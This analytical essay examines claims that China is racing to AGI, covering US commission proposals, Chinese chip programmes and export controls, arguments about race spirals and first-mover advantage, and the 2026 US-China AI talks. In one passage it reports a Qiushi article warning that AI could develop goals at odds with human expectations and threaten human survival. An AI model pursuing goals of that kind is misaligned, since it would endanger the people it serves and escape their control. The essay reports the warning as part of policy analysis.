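Chinese government policy has stayed focused on applications. In August 2025 the State Council followed up the "AI+" initiative with a detailed plan. Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He thought they cared more about efficient models, wide adoption, and AI in robots and other physical products. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, gave a similar account in September but put more emphasis on the state's wish to monitor and steer how people use AI.

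The spending gap was also still very large. According to Chan, Microsoft alone had spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, more than Alibaba planned to spend in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chinese labs made up some of the difference with more efficient designs and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation is a form of fast following, though Chan thought Chinese labs were also making real innovations.

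Chan did find a "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, for semiconductors. The government wants a supply chain that foreign export controls can't cut off, and Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers working towards it. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures". Nvidia alone held 90 percent or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had about 41 percent.

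The chip programme is important evidence both for and against the idea that China is racing to AGI. It is an example of a Chinese national push, with a public goal and a company in charge, and nobody has pointed to anything similar for AGI. But it would remove the biggest practical obstacle to an AGI programme if the leadership later wanted one. Astral Codex Ten puts catching up in chip production first when describing China's "fast follow" plan.

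The Party now seems to take very powerful AI seriously. ChinaTalk's review of 2025 says that the experts who briefed the Politburo that spring were more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who warn about its dangers, than like Yann LeCun, who is known for playing them down. In November 2026, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. The article makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never thought about superintelligence. But it did not call for slowing down, and a government that believes in the danger could respond by being cautious or by racing.

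### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would face limits on deploying models with restricted technology overseas, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

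The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that a draft revision of China's export controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

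The draft suggests that Beijing thinks some Chinese AI is now good enough to guard, which supports the claim that China is following closely. It doesn't show whether the companies that built that AI are aiming at AGI, and it doesn't fund AGI research. It also isn't evidence of a crash programme, since export controls restrict where technology can go and don't pool chips. The United States had controlled exports of AI chips for years without starting a national AGI project.

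At the end of 2026, Helberg's sentence fairly describes several Chinese companies. They say they want AGI, and the best of them are months behind American companies. The state helps pay for some of the research, but there is still no public evidence that it directs a crash programme.

According to AsiaOne, Reuters found in July that Chinese authorities had talked to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions would not be a crash programme either, but they would make it harder for outsiders to judge the companies' progress.

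## Whether racing makes sense, and what Washington did next

Lovely also argued that American officials who announce a race without evidence may cause the race they warn about. That could be true even if Helberg is right about Chinese companies, because it depends on how the two governments react to each other.

### How the claim could come true

The argument runs as follows:

1. American officials say that China is racing to AGI.
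2. The United States puts money into its own effort, gives AI companies priority for supplies and restricts what China can buy.
3. Chinese leaders can't tell whether this is a precaution or a bid for dominance, so they start a programme of their own.
4. American officials point to the Chinese programme as proof that they were right.

Scholars of international relations call this kind of spiral a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look like threats to another. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) apply the idea to AI in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They call race talk a possible "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it.

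*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) describes a loop that doesn't require a Chinese crash programme. Officials use claims about a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, Nvidia sold China a weakened chip, the H800, to comply with US export controls. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, and American officials treated the model's success as a reason for more controls.

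The full sequence has not happened with AGI so far. American officials have talked about a race for years, but there is no public sign of a Chinese crash programme. Semiconductors are a better example, because China does have a national push there, and its state media wrote that sanctions only force Chinese firms to innovate. But the commissioners dated heavy state investment in chips to 2014, eight years before the broad American controls of October 2022. The controls therefore didn't start the push, though they may have made it more urgent.

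Race talk could also do harm by weakening the people in China who would argue for caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, just as the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it is direct evidence of the effect Lovely feared.

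### The missile gap

Lovely's historical example was the missile gap, the false alarm about Soviet missiles that John F. Kennedy used in his 1960 presidential campaign. In Obsolete, Lovely put the number of Soviet missiles at four, as historians often do, although the American intelligence estimate of September 1961 was 10 to 25 launchers. Both figures were far below what the hawks had predicted.

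The comparison fits Lovely's argument about consequences quite well. The public couldn't check the claim, politicians found it useful, and correcting it did not stop the build-up. The United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

It fits the dispute about China less well. The missile gap was a claim about numbers, which satellites could settle, whereas Helberg made a claim about what China was trying to do. AI models are also much easier to inspect than missiles were. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and compare them with American ones, so a false claim that China had taken the lead would probably not last long. (This doesn't help with models that companies keep to themselves.)

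In one respect, the missile hawks had better evidence than Helberg. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted publicly about mass-producing missiles. The Chinese government has made no similar boast about AGI.

Gwern preferred a comparison with the Manhattan Project itself. Its leaders had set out to beat Hitler to the bomb, and Gwern argued that once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project, the leaders should have asked what the bomb was for. This comparison is closer to the commission's proposal because the Manhattan Project was a crash programme that outlived its original justification.

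### The case for going first

Kuiken argues that the US should race so that a democracy reaches AGI first. "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," he told Axios. Helberg argues from history that the first countries to exploit a new technology can shift the balance of power. If so, it matters a great deal which country is first with AGI.

Someone can share Kuiken's preference and still oppose racing. His argument holds only if the advantage of being first lasts long enough to matter and the race doesn't make AGI so dangerous that the winner loses too.

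Arbel and Tokson doubt that the advantage would last, because knowledge about AI leaks easily. OpenAI revealed little about how it built o1, but releasing it showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Anthropic also reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers.

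They admit that some technological leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, because both depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. An American lead in AI might last longer if it rested on chips and data centres rather than research ideas.

They also consider AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a large one. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow this down. If they are wrong, a lead of a few months could matter far more than they think, and the case for racing is much stronger. But faster improvement would also leave less time to check that the system is safe.

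### What to do with a lead

Gwern accepted for the sake of argument that the United States would win, perhaps by a year or two. He then set out what would follow:

1. The United States races to AGI and wins.
2. Other countries, now knowing that AGI is possible, start racing to build their own.
3. "???"
4. "Profit!"

The joke is about the missing step. In Gwern's version, Xi declares a national emergency, and the United States has about a year before China catches up. The United States could hack Chinese AI programmes to sabotage them, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and back the ban with air strikes. It could also license the technology to China, or simply enjoy rapid economic growth in the meantime. In a longer version, *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he also asks why supporters of a race are so sure that the government of the day would carry out whatever plan they have in mind.

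The history of the bomb suggests this is a fair question. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, at least twice the lead that Gwern imagined. It proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered one answer in a 2024 essay, which Transformer summarises. Under his "entente strategy", a group of allied democracies would build powerful AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries that became liberal democracies would then be offered a share of the economic benefits, and the others would face a much stronger military. This explains what the lead is for, but it assumes that China, which has nuclear weapons, would accept the terms. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, since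 many of their systems aren't connected to networks.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that China might not wait for the United States to finish an AGI Manhattan Project. If Chinese leaders believed the project was about to give the United States lasting dominance, they would have a strong reason to stop it. They could start with spying and cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and in an extreme case attack the data centres. The authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

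Wang was an unexpected critic of the idea, because the day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 he had run a full-page newspaper advertisement that read, "America Must Win the AI War." The two positions are compatible, because *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an open bid to monopolise superintelligence but favours competing hard with China on chips and military AI.

The sabotage argument depends on Chinese leaders taking AGI seriously and being able to detect the American project in advance. In 2025 they mostly acted as if they had other priorities, and contracts spread over several companies would be a less obvious target than one secret site. But announcing a Manhattan Project would make both conditions more likely.

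### Safety

In the 2024 report, the commissioners asked Congress to order an investigation of safety testing for consumer products and medical devices imported from China, but they did not ask for any safety testing of AGI. Critics in forum discussions of Lovely's article thought this omission was worse than the name "Manhattan".

When Axios asked about loss of control, Kuiken had said only that there were risks to confront along the way. In the same interview, Axios asked Schriver whether a race called for more regulation. He said the Trump administration wasn't "completely allergic" to regulation and that he wasn't concerned yet.

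Supporters of a race will find it hard to defend leaving safety until later, since the purpose of a race is to leave less time. The commissioners had a better argument that they didn't use. A government that pays for a project can make tests and security measures a condition of the contract, which is much harder to do with companies competing against each other.

### What became of the recommendation

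Congress does not appear to have enacted the AGI programme, the multiyear contracting authority or the DX rating. In early 2025, Axios reported that lawmakers were busy with the budget and that the commissioners were still circulating their report.

A year later, the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) listed ten key recommendations, and none of the nine public ones calls for an AGI programme. The other is in a classified annex and concerns "advanced technology competition" with China, so it could be about AI. The commissioners also wanted Chinese customers to rent the best American AI chips through the cloud instead of buying them.

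They did propose a national goal for another technology, "Quantum First" by 2030. To support it, they wrote that the commission "presumes that China is actively racing" to build quantum computers that could break codes, and that China is probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken argued something similar about AGI, but here the commissioners openly call the claim a presumption. Lovely would have had much less to object to if Helberg had said in 2024 that he presumed China was racing.

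By November 2026 Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken had risen to vice chair. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's "bid to control the AI stack", meaning everything from chips to models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, the commissioners wanted independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models before Americans could use them for certain sensitive purposes. They also wanted companies exporting advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales wouldn't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needed. The summary doesn't mention an AGI programme, so the commission seems to have dropped Kuiken's best-known proposal.

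Helberg did well too. He joined the Trump administration as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment.

### A race to something else

The executive branch adopted the language of a race but not the commission's programme. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But its main measures are removing regulations, speeding up the construction of data centres and getting more people to use American AI. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

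Officials also kept comparing AI efforts to the Manhattan Project. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November the White House likened its new Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. Genesis is a large national project, led by the Department of Energy, that combines AI with the government's supercomputers and data. Its goal is to speed up scientific research rather than to build AGI.

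In Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects to comparing the AI race to the Manhattan Project. He argues that the comparison makes the situation sound more orderly than it is, because AI came out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 comes closer to what Lovely feared. It refers to an "AI arms race", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth was ordering the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, not to build AGI, but he stated the trade-off between speed and safety that the commissioners had not mentioned.

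The commission's recommendation therefore seems to have had little effect on what the government did. The commission probably deserves little credit or blame for the race framing either, since another congressional commission, chaired by Schmidt, had warned in 2021 that China's AI progress should "concern all Americans".

### Who wanted a race

Transformer also suggests that the idea spread because it was useful to AI companies. Its best example is from 2017, when, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Helberg's claim was therefore at least seven years old when he made it to Reuters, and it had lacked support in 2017 too.

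Companies have since used the race to argue for military contracts and against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the planned AI Action Plan and used it to support every request.

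This is good evidence that companies promoted the idea, but companies can profit from saying something true. They also used the idea to ask for opposite policies. Anthropic said the United States would win by keeping advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia said it would win by sharing its technology with the world. Some of the people behind the Biden administration's chip controls came from research institutes that worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

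Defenders of the race framing answer that the danger is real regardless of who profits from describing it. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that a country behind in AI would "fall behind everywhere", including militarily. At a hearing in June 2026, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was another country setting the global standard. Defenders can also point out that Chinese companies caught up faster than many Americans expected. These arguments support wanting to stay ahead, whether or not China has a crash programme.

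### The talks of 2026

A few months later, Bessent was describing agreements with China. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) explains that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue could be about AI of any kind, despite its name.

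They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day after the commission released its 2026 report. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two years earlier in Peru, three days before the commission called for its Manhattan Project, Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

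The two governments still disagreed on much at the Shenzhen meeting. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American chip restrictions would test the improved relationship.

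The talks make it harder to claim that a race is unavoidable, since both governments found risks they would rather manage together. Some American companies also showed that they could slow down without waiting for China. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and that it paused training of its most capable models.

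But rivals can talk and race at the same time. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for decades. Reports of the September and November meetings mention no limit on how powerful either country's models can become or how quickly companies can build them. Such a limit would be a much better test of whether the two countries can avoid a race, and each would need a way to check the other's compliance.
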